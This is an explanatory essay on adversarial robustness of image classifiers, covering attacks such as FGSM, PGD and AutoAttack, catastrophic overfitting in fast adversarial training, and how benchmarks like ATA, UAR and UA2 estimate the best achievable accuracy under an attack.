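# Estimating the best achievable accuracy under an attack with adversarially trained reference models

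## Robust accuracy and why it needs a yardstick

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. After a change too small to notice, a network called GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Each pixel value could change by at most 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

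Such a tiny change works because there are so many pixels. A network is trained using a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same small amount ε in that direction. If a unit in the network adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, its total shifts by about ε·m·n. For a typical ImageNet picture, n is above 150,000, so the shift can be large even when ε is small.

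An attack, written P, is a procedure that changes an input, within stated limits, to make a classifier err. All the changed versions that those limits permit make up the input's perturbation set, and a number ε, the attack strength, sets the size of the set. Raising ε adds versions to the set without removing any, which makes it easier for the attacker to find one that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers usually pick ε small enough that the right answer is the same across the whole set, so that every altered picture of a panda, for example, still shows a panda.

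Robust accuracy, written acc(h, P) for a model h, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. It can be much lower than ordinary ("clean") accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a conventionally trained network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

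That limit of 8/255 is only one way to restrict an attacker. The benchmarks that later sections examine use these kinds of attack:

- An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε.
- An ℓ2 attack must keep the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) below ε.
- An ℓ1 attack must keep the sum of all the absolute changes below ε, so it can spend everything on a few pixels.
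- Spatial warps move pixels instead of repainting them. StAdv finds a small displacement for each pixel, and the elastic attack smooths the displacements so that the picture bends like rubber.
- Colour shifts (the ReColor attack) map each colour to a nearby one, with similar changes for neighbouring pixels.
- JPEG attacks alter the frequency values that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, then convert the result back to pixels.

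Two other groups of attacks appear occasionally. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) added fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise, each tuned to mislead the model as much as possible. Attacks in the second group limit how far the image can change as measured by LPIPS, a distance that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel differences do.

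The symbol ε stands for a different quantity in each of these attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested ℓ1 attacks up to ε = 30, ℓ2 attacks up to 2.5 and ℓ∞ attacks up to 0.1. We can't tell from those three numbers which attack is hardest to withstand.

### Searching for the worst change

A perturbation set holds far too many pictures to try them all, so an attacker has to search. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leads out of the permitted set, PGD moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point. Then it repeats, often some tens of times. For an ℓ∞ limit, one step is

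x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) ),

where L is the loss, α the step size and Π the move back into the set.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a few images. The runs ended at many different points in the set of allowed changes but had nearly the same loss, and none reached a much higher loss than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much more damaging changes than PGD does.

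PGD, as people ran it, overestimated the robust accuracy of many defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to the use of a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when a network is extremely confident. On one CIFAR-10 model, rounding made the computed gradient exactly zero at almost every pixel, so PGD had little to follow and the model looked robust. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the attack work again.

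Their remedy was AutoAttack, now the standard test. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size,
- the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs,
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer,
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

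A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst permitted change, because a search can fail either when there is nothing to find or when the search is poor. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), which makes it infeasible in practice for large ones. AutoAttack narrows the gap between measured and worst-case accuracy by an unknown amount, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, have since built ensembles that match or beat it on most of the 13 defences they held out for testing. They also found that rankings depend heavily on ε. When they moved ε away from the leaderboard's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by five places or more under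 ℓ2 attacks.

### Training on attacked inputs

The most successful way to make a network robust is to train it on the attack. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training makes the average loss small after an attacker has done its worst. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

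min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD solves approximately in practice, and the trainer's is the outer minimum. Each training step attacks the current network, then adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the resulting damaged pictures. The next step generates new damaged pictures because the old ones may no longer fool the adjusted network. A network trained against a weak attack can still fail against a stronger one.

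Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training to cut a network's error on handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9% under their one-step attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy. The leader in 2026, a much larger network trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

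### Comparing scores under unequal attacks

A robust accuracy of 73.71% is harder to judge than a clean accuracy, which can be roughly judged by comparison with ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made that comparison for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. They averaged 87.49% on clean pictures, 12 points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%. (Bunzel complains that papers on robustness almost never report the ordinary model's score.) The same 98 models averaged 53.44% under attack, but there is no comparable reference figure for that average, because nobody has established how many of those pictures any classifier could get right at 8/255.

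With a single attack this is only a nuisance, because models can still be compared with one another. It becomes a real problem with several attacks, because the raw scores don't show where a model has the most room to improve. Suppose a model scores 60% under attack A and 20% under attack B. If the best achievable accuracy is 90% under A and 25% under B, the model already achieves two thirds of what is possible under A and four fifths under B. The next round of work should then go into A, even though the model's score under B is lower.

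The best achievable robust accuracy can be low even when a perfect classifier exists for unattacked inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive every ε. An attacker may move a point by up to ε, which is always enough to reach a stretch with the other label, so the classifier that is perfect on unattacked points has a robust accuracy of 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. That 50% is the best achievable robust accuracy, though it would look very poor to someone who saw only the score.

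In the toy case, the attack can turn an input into a genuine member of the other class. Small values of ε are supposed to prevent this for photographs, but tests against many attacks often use much larger values, because small ones can miss a lack of robustness. Kang and colleagues used elastic warps of increasing size to attack a network trained on ℓ2 changes. The network seemed to withstand small warps well, and it became clear only at large sizes that its robustness had not carried over. A benchmark has to include severe attacks to detect this, and its users then have to interpret low scores.

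The obvious ways to combine several scores into one do not help. Take a plain average first, with a second invented defence that does better under A and much worse under B:

| | Under A (best possible 90%) | Under B (best possible 25%) | Plain average | Average share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 73% |
| Defence 2 | 75% | 5% | 40% | 52% |

The plain averages are equal, even though the second defence loses four fifths of the best achievable accuracy under B. The loss has little effect on the average because that best accuracy is already low. An easy attack allows a wider range of scores, so it dominates the mean.

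The other common summary counts a picture as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack in the set. This has the opposite fault, because the hardest attack dominates the score. With B in the set, no model can score above 25%, however well it handles the other attacks. Defence 1 can score at most 20%, and raising its accuracy under A from 60% to 85% would not lift that cap. Dai and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which even the best model can only guess under one of the attacks. On a task with ten classes, adding such an attack pushes every model's score to about 10% or lower, and the differences between good and bad defences mostly disappear.

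They divide model h's robust accuracy against attack P, acc(h, P), by acc*(P), the highest robust accuracy that any model could reach against P. Kang and colleagues had earlier done this in a different form. The ratio acc(h, P) / acc*(P) is the share of the achievable accuracy that h reaches, and it can be compared across attacks in a way that raw accuracy cannot. The last column of the table shows this ratio, which breaks the tie.

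The ceilings in the table were made up. For real attacks on real photographs, acc* is unknown, and it is harder to determine than the robust accuracy of a single network because it depends on the best of all possible networks as well as the worst of all permitted changes. Using the best result so far as the ceiling is risky. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues would have set the ceiling at 44%, and a later network beat that by almost 30 points. Scionis and colleagues nevertheless use a baseline of this type, the highest robustness that any model in their pool reaches at each ε. Dai and colleagues say that they do not know the optimal values, and instead use the accuracy of networks they adversarially trained on each attack separately.

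## What "the optimal accuracy under an attack" can mean

A score that divides by the best achievable accuracy needs a definition of it. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues write

acc*(P) = 1 − min over h in H of err(h; P),

where H is a set of candidate classifiers and err(h; P) is 1 − acc(h, P). The attack takes the model as one of its inputs, which means that every h in H faces its own changed pictures. That detail looks harmless, but a model can exploit it.

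The formula is undefined until we choose four things: which classifiers belong to H, which images count towards the error, whether P finds the worst permitted change or only the worst one that some program finds, and what the correct label is for an image after the change. Two people who choose differently can get values for "the optimal accuracy" that differ by tens of percentage points.

### Which classifiers, and on which pictures

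The widest H contains every possible classifier, including rules that nobody could write down or train. A narrower H contains only the functions that one network architecture can compute under some setting of its parameters. An even narrower H contains only the networks that one training recipe produces on that architecture, one for each seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run).

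Enlarging H can never lower the optimal accuracy, because the larger class still contains the best classifier from the smaller one. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) states this in terms of loss and gives two examples of a smaller class: classifiers with a fixed architecture, and deterministic classifiers, which are a subset of those that may answer at random. To illustrate the second, suppose an attacker can turn any two of three pictures from different classes into the same image, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give one answer for each shared image, so it can protect only one of the three pictures and scores 33%. A classifier that flips a fair coin between the two candidate labels scores 50% on average, provided the attacker must choose the image before knowing the result of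 the flip. The optimum over "every possible classifier" therefore depends on whether random answers are allowed.

The accuracy that one training recipe reaches is only a lower bound on the best accuracy its architecture can reach. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with more than 20 recipes, keeping the data and the number of passes through it fixed. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 started at 32.46% for the weakest recipe. Plain PGD training reached 44.33%, and PGD training that also kept a running average of the parameters reached the highest accuracy, 50.49%. The optimum for ResNet-18 against AutoAttack on that test set must therefore be at least that high. Someone who had tried only plain PGD training would have put it about six points lower.

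The optimal accuracy depends just as much on the choice of pictures. The training objective of Mądry and colleagues averages over the true distribution, meaning all possible pictures, weighted by how often they occur. Nobody can compute that average, so leaderboards use a test set, and exact calculations of the optimum use some other finite set, often the training set.

If H is unrestricted, the optimum on a finite set of pictures can be very high, because H then includes a rule that stores the right answer for every picture in the set and for all its permitted versions. This rule fails only where the perturbation sets of two differently labelled pictures overlap. If no such pair exists, the optimum is 100%, even though the rule may be useless on new pictures. On a three-class version of CIFAR-10, Dai, Ding and colleagues found an optimum close to 100% at an attack strength where an adversarially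 trained network reached only about 40%.

There is a weak inequality here. For one fixed classifier, accuracy on a random sample equals true accuracy on average. For an optimum the sample figure is on average at least as high, because whoever picks the best classifier after seeing the sample can profit from its quirks:

average over samples S of [ max over h of acc on S ] ≥ max over h of true acc.

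It holds only on average, and an unlucky sample can have an optimum below the true one.

The optimal accuracy on a training set can be higher or lower than a classifier's accuracy on a test set. Suppose that two of four training pictures have different labels and the attacker can turn both into the same image, while four test pictures are all far apart. No deterministic classifier can exceed 75% on the training pictures, but one could score 100% on the test pictures. If the two sets were swapped, the training-set optimum would be 100% and the test accuracy could be at most 75%. A test accuracy of 50% and a training-set optimum of 100% therefore do not show that 50 points of improvement are available on the test set.

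### Which attacker, and which label

Dai and colleagues define P as an exact attack. For a given picture and model, it returns the permitted version of the picture with the highest loss, so if the loss counts mistakes, it finds a mistake whenever one exists. A real attack is a search and can miss one. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with searches of different lengths, using the same perturbation set each time. The network's accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against 20 steps.

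Here, one attack is weaker than another if, whenever it fools a model on a picture, the other attack fools that model on that picture too. The optimal accuracy under the weaker attack is then at least as high as under the stronger one, because the model that does best under the stronger attack scores at least as well under the weaker one. Any search is weaker, in this sense, than the exact attack on the set it searches. The exact attack on a perturbation set is also weaker than the exact attack on a larger set that contains it.

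But two searches often fail the condition. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on single-step attacks on ImageNet. Its accuracy against the single-step attack was 73.5% when each colour value could change by 2 (out of 255) and 74.5% when it could change by 8. A single step moves the values by the full ε without testing smaller changes, so a larger ε doesn't necessarily make a search stronger.

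The optimal accuracies under two types of attack can be ordered if one attack permits every change that the other permits. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If none changes by more than 8/255 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 1.75 therefore permits everything that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits, so the optimal accuracy under it cannot be higher. At the more common ℓ2 limit of 0.5, neither set of changes contains the other, since an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its whole change on one pixel, and the order of the two optima is not fixed.

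Benchmarks keep an image's original label after the attack, which works while ε is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable accuracy is then 10%. They cite an earlier paper in which Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 but tested their models only with FGSM. The accuracy could exceed 10% because FGSM did not produce the uniform grey images.

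One remedy is to forbid perturbed images that no longer show the original class, which is roughly how Dai and colleagues describe their space of attacks. This shrinks the perturbation sets, so it cannot lower the optimum, but someone has to judge which images still show the original class. Another remedy is to relabel inputs after the attack. In the toy example of Zhang and colleagues, where labels alternate along a line, the optimum is 50% because each point keeps its old label after the attacker moves it. If each point took the label of the stretch where it landed, the optimum would be 100%. Relabelling changes what counts as a mistake, so in general it can raise or lower the optimum.

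### Catastrophic overfitting

These distinctions matter most when a model trains on a weak search. FGSM is attractive for training because it needs one gradient per picture, while PGD needs seven or ten. With changes of up to 16 out of 255, an Inception network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step attacks scored 73.9% against the single-step attack but only 1.5% against a version that took many small steps within the same limit. An ordinary network scored 0.7% against the many-step version, so the training had provided almost nothing beyond resistance to single steps.

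Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM could score higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. An exact attack could never produce this result, because the perturbation set includes the unchanged picture. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and they argued that the step leaves a simple pattern from which the network can learn to infer the label.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general account. Training on a single-step attack makes the loss small at the one point that the attack returns. A flexible network can achieve this either by being robust across the whole perturbation set or by having a loss that curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there does not point toward damaging changes. In the second case, the attack returns a harmless change even though damaging ones remain close by.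 Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this sharp curvature in Inception v3. Single-step changes computed on an ordinary Inception v3 raised the error of Inception v4 to 39.2%, while changes computed on the adversarially trained version raised it only to 31.1%. The training had made the attack itself weaker, which they compare to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that its designer did not intend.

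Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the collapse catastrophic overfitting and showed how little separates success from failure. They trained the same small architecture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
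| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The clean accuracies give no hint of which two models have failed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 through the collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, its test accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. FGSM finds the exact worst ℓ∞ change if the gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. To check how close the model was to this condition, they measured the cosine between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point nearby, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated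 directions. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. The random start that prevented the collapse in the table stopped helping at 10/255, and even two-step PGD training collapsed at larger ε.

Measuring accuracy under FGSM on new test pictures does not reveal catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses that this accuracy rises on training and test pictures alike, because the model has overfitted to the attack and not to the data. The training loss is also a poor indicator. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's parameters every 100 batches. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the parameters stayed robust throughout. When Pan moved in a straight line from the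 averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, 69–77% of the robustness disappeared while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level.

Pan concludes that the parameters drift because nothing in the loss pulls them back. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, instead compare catastrophic overfitting to backdoors, hidden patterns that trigger a particular answer from a network. Kurakin and colleagues suspected something similar in 2016. Pan's more practical finding is that one network's accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD but collapsed under ten steps, so a check slightly stronger than FGSM can overestimate accuracy as badly as FGSM does.

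### Which number deserves the name

Suppose someone wants the optimal accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and has only the results of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. The collapsed network's accuracy is 86.7% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. A network trained on ten-step PGD reaches 50.48% under a 50-step test.

If P means FGSM, then acc*(FGSM) is at least 86.7%, because a member of H reaches that accuracy. But 86.7% would be an absurd reference value. Just before its collapse, the same network scored 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD, so its modest robustness was mostly real. Dividing FGSM accuracy by 86.7% would give the network a score of about 0.5 before the collapse and 1 after it, even though an attack with a few more steps beats the collapsed network every time.

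"Optimum" should mean the best accuracy against the exact attack. A model cannot inflate this accuracy by making the attack's search fail, and it is the quantity that both Mądry and colleagues and Dai and colleagues formulated. Nobody can compute it for a ResNet-18. Neither 50.48% nor 0.0% is this optimum. A better training recipe might beat 50.48%, and a stronger search might lower the score of the network that achieved it. The 0.0% is the score of a bad model.

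This conclusion fits some attacks poorly. The ℓ∞ attack has a precisely defined perturbation set, and FGSM and PGD are two ways of searching it. StAdv, as Dai and colleagues run it, penalises uneven pixel displacements instead of forbidding them, so the search procedure partly determines which warped images an attacker can produce. For such an attack, the best accuracy against this particular algorithm may be the only optimum available, and a model could still inflate it.

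What a reference model directly estimates is more modest than any of these optima: the accuracy that one recipe reaches, on one architecture, against one attack algorithm. For a fixed test set with its original labels, the inequalities place it as follows:

- accuracy of the reference model against the algorithm ≤ optimum over all classifiers against the algorithm
- optimum over all classifiers against the exact attack ≤ optimum over all classifiers against the algorithm

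Both left-hand quantities have the same upper bound, but either can be the larger. The reference accuracy can be above or below the optimum it estimates, because a small architecture and imperfect training lower it, while a weak search raises it.

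## Adversarial Training Accuracy: the 2019 stand-in

In 2019, Kang and colleagues set out to measure how well a defence built for one attack works against attacks its designers had not anticipated. Accuracy alone doesn't show how hard an attack is, so they compared each defence with networks trained on the attack used in the test. The code they released with the paper defines Adversarial Training Accuracy, ATA(A, ε), as the best accuracy that adversarially trained models achieve against an attack of type A and strength ε.

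To find it, they first fixed one architecture per dataset. For CIFAR-10 this was ResNet-56. For ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth of ImageNet's thousand classes, it was the larger ResNet-50. They then trained a series of these networks on attack A, each at its own strength ε′, with ε′ rising by factors of 2. Finally they tested every network in the series at the strength of interest, ε, and kept the highest accuracy:

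ATA(A, ε) = max over ε′ of acc(h trained on A at ε′, A at ε).

The candidate classifiers here are a handful of networks that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in the strength of the attack they trained on. Anyone with enough computing power can find the maximum accuracy over this set, but it is far below the maximum over all classifiers.

### Why the best network may have trained at another strength

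The best training strength for a test at ε is not necessarily ε, because training at a larger strength than necessary lowers accuracy. In the announcement that OpenAI published with the paper, Kang and colleagues plot accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack for networks trained at increasing strengths. Accuracy peaks at a training strength of 8 (out of 255), which is already enough to resist the attack. Training at larger strengths lowers clean accuracy, which also lowers accuracy under attack because images the network misclassifies without an attack still count as errors.

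Training at a larger strength can also help because the training attack searches less thoroughly than the test attack, taking 10 or 30 steps rather than 200. A network trained at exactly ε is exposed only to the changes that a short search finds within that limit. Training at 2ε exposes it to larger changes, which may leave some margin against a longer search. The advantage may reverse again at the top of the range, if the training pictures are so badly damaged that the network learns little from them. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger for a given attack, so trying the whole series is safer than assuming that ε′ = ε works best. The released code also lets users set an upper limit on ε′ for each attack.

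The 200 steps were probably more than enough. The results barely changed when Kang and colleagues repeated their main evaluation with 50 steps, or when they repeated part of it with new seeds.

The goal of the search matters more for interpreting the numbers. Each attack tried to get the picture classified as a randomly chosen wrong class. An attacker who only wants a mistake can aim for the nearest wrong class, such as "husky" for a picture of a wolf. Getting the same picture classified as "teapot" is much harder. The optimal accuracy against a random-target attack is therefore at least as high as against an exact attack that accepts any mistake.

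The published CIFAR-10 values show how much an easier attack can raise ATA. Kang and colleagues report an ATA of 71.3% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. That is less than three points below the 2026 leader on RobustBench, a far larger network tested at the same limit but against attacks that count any misclassification as a success. A ResNet-56 from 2019 was surely not that robust, so much of its score must come from the easier test. This is not a problem within the benchmark, where the defence and the reference face the same random-target attack, but ATA values are not comparable with leaderboard accuracies.

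### Choosing strengths that are equally hard

Since ε measures something different in each attack, Kang and colleagues used ATA to find strengths that were about equally hard to withstand. For ℓ∞ they took 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. For every other attack they looked for six strengths whose ATA values were close to those of the six ℓ∞ strengths.

An ordinary network needs no adversarial training, but it is poorly suited to calibration because an attack uses a large budget only when it has to. Kang and colleagues show a photograph of a coffee pot after the same strong attack on three networks, and the photograph is more distorted when the network's defence is stronger. An undefended network fails after so little distortion that its results are little help in judging how severe the attack can become. To set the limits of the range, they looked at attacked pictures and took the widest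 range in which people could still recognise the object. They warn that too narrow a range can reverse a conclusion about robustness.

The released tables cover ten attacks on ImageNet-100 and six on CIFAR-10. Four of the ImageNet-100 rows are below, with each strength in brackets after the ATA value in per cent:

| Attack | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
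| ℓ∞ | 84.6 (1) | 82.1 (2) | 76.2 (4) | 66.9 (8) | 40.1 (16) | 12.9 (32) | 362.8 |
| ℓ∞-JPEG | 85.0 (0.0625) | 83.2 (0.125) | 79.3 (0.25) | 72.8 (0.5) | 34.8 (1) | 1.1 (2) | 356.2 |
| Elastic | 85.9 (0.25) | 83.2 (0.5) | 78.1 (2) | 75.6 (4) | 57.0 (8) | 22.5 (16) | 402.3 |
| Fog | 85.8 (128) | 83.8 (256) | 79.0 (512) | 68.4 (2,048) | 67.9 (4,096) | 64.7 (8,192) | 449.6 |

(ℓ∞-JPEG limits how far each of the frequency values in JPEG's encoding may move.)

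The calibration works well for mild attacks. Across all ten attacks, ATA lies between 84.0% and 85.9% at the first strength and between 76.2% and 79.8% at the third. At the sixth, it ranges from 1.1% to 64.7%, so the attacks differ widely in difficulty at that strength.

Fog is an exception, since its strength quadruples from the fourth column to the sixth, yet ATA falls by less than four points. Perhaps a network trained on heavy fog stays accurate under nearly any fog this attack can generate. The requirement that people can still recognise the picture may also have limited fog's strength before it became as damaging as ℓ∞ changes of 32.

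The 1.1% for JPEG is barely above the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 classes, so the best network in the series had learned almost nothing that worked under the attack. We cannot tell from ATA whether no classifier could do much better at that attack strength or whether adversarial training failed on a problem that another method could solve.

The order of some values in the table can be checked with geometry. An ImageNet picture at the resolution used here has 150,528 colour values, and the square root of that is about 388. An ℓ2 limit of 4,800, the largest in the release, therefore allows a change of about 12 to every value at once. This attack can make any change that an ℓ∞ attack of strength 8 can, so the optimal accuracy under it cannot be higher than under the ℓ∞ attack. The ATA values are consistent with this, at 19.9% for the ℓ2 attack and 66.9% for the ℓ∞ attack. The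 ℓ2 limits of 600, 1,200 and 2,400 likewise cover the ℓ∞ attacks of strength 1, 2 and 4 respectively, and those ATA values are also in the right order. This check doesn't show that the values are accurate, because their order would be the same if all of them were ten points too low.

Because ATA also sets the strengths, a poor training run can skew the test before any defence is scored. If training on snow went badly, ATA for snow would be too low at every strength, and the calibrated snow strengths would be too mild. Every defence would then face an easier snow test than the ℓ∞ row suggests.

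### From ATA to a score

Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR, adds up a defence's accuracy at the six strengths and divides by the sum of the six ATA values:

UAR(A, h) = 100 × [acc(h, A at ε₁) + … + acc(h, A at ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)].

The score is a ratio of sums, so attack strengths with a high ATA carry more weight than they would in an average of six separate ratios.

Take an invented defence that scores 80%, 74%, 55%, 35%, 12% and 2% against the six elastic attacks on ImageNet-100. Its accuracies sum to 258. The elastic row of the table sums to 402.3, so

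UAR = 100 × 258 / 402.3 ≈ 64.1.

Scoring this defence doesn't require training any networks, because the denominator is already public and the numerator takes six test runs per attack. A large part of the benchmark's appeal was that the compute-intensive reference networks needed training only once. Every later defence is therefore compared with the same 2019 ResNet-50 runs, whatever its own architecture. Kang and colleagues advise keeping the reference architecture fixed.

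Comparing a defence with specialists, which are networks trained on a single attack, was already common practice. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, and Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, both compared networks trained on several attacks with specialists. UAR divides by the specialist's accuracy, and ATA adds the search over training strengths.

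According to Kang and colleagues, a UAR near 100 against an unforeseen attack implies performance comparable to that of a defence with prior knowledge of the attack. This slightly overstates how well such defences score. The best network trained on ℓ∞ changes in the paper's main table scored 89.1 against ℓ∞ attacks.

The missing points come from the denominator, which takes the best network at each strength separately. Imagine only two strengths and two reference networks. The first trained on mild attacks and scores 80% under the mild test and 10% under the severe one. The second trained on severe attacks and scores 60% and 40%. ATA is then 80% for the mild test and 40% for the severe one, a total of 120. The first network's total is 90, for a UAR of 75, and the second's is 100, for a UAR of 83. Neither can reach 100, because ATA describes a composite that no single network in the series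 matches. In general,

sum over strengths of [ max over networks of accuracy ] ≥ max over networks of [ sum over strengths of accuracy ],

and the two sides are equal only if one network is the best, or tied for best, at all six strengths.

On the real ℓ∞ row, a score of 89.1 corresponds to accuracies that sum to about 323 out of 362.8, so the network was on average between six and seven points behind the best network at each strength. If other attacks behave like ℓ∞, a defence that scores 85 against an attack it has never seen is closer to networks trained on that attack than its distance from 100 suggests, because the best single ℓ∞-trained network in that table scores only four points higher. A user who wants 100 to mean "as good as one network trained on this attack" would have to divide by the right-hand side of the inequality instead, which would make the comparison less demanding at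 each separate strength.

### What the scores showed

To summarise a defence in one number, Kang and colleagues averaged its UAR over the n attacks in their suite:

mUAR(h) = [UAR(A₁, h) + … + UAR(Aₙ, h)] / n.

A network with no training against attacks had an mUAR of 14.0. The score is above zero because such a network still gets some pictures right when the changes are mild. Adversarial training on ℓ2 changes raised the mUAR to 50.7. Joint training, in which a network learns from more than one type of attack, reached 50.9.

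Training on a single, ordinary attack therefore recovered about half of what specialists achieve, averaged over the suite. That is a large gain over 14.0, but joint training recovered almost none of the other half. The 0.2 difference between the two methods is too small to rank them.

Joint training did not generalize well to new images. Kang and colleagues trained the deeper ResNet-101 on ℓ∞ changes of strength 8 together with elastic warps of strength 4. The network's accuracy under the two attacks was 90% and 91% on training images, but only 49% and 46% on validation images. Since it could resist both attacks on the training images, a lack of capacity alone does not explain the poor validation results. The same weakness could lower the accuracy of the reference networks, which are trained in much the same way, but it is unclear from these runs by how much.

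A defence can also average near 50 while doing badly against some attacks. In the announcement, Kang and colleagues compare networks trained on ℓ∞ changes of increasing strength. Accuracy at first improves against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, but beyond a certain strength it falls against ℓ1 attacks and stays about the same against ℓ∞ attacks. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would see no reason to stop increasing the strength. Adding ℓ2 attacks would not help much, because Kang and colleagues found that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests give very similar information. They suggest starting with ℓ1, ℓ2-JPEG, Elastic and Fog attacks instead.

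Almost every adversarially trained model did worse than an undefended one on fog, brightness and contrast changes that were not tuned to mislead the network. UAR measures only a defence's resistance to an optimising attacker, relative to a specialist's, so a high score does not guarantee accuracy under ordinary conditions such as fog.

### The 2023 rewrite drops the reference models

In October 2023, Kang and colleagues published a thorough rewrite of the paper under the same title, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author. It has nineteen attacks outside the ℓp family, eighteen of them new, and a new score called Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2. The score is a plain average of robust accuracy over eight core attacks:

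UA2(h) = [acc(h, A₁ at ε₁) + … + acc(h, A₈ at ε₈)] / 8.

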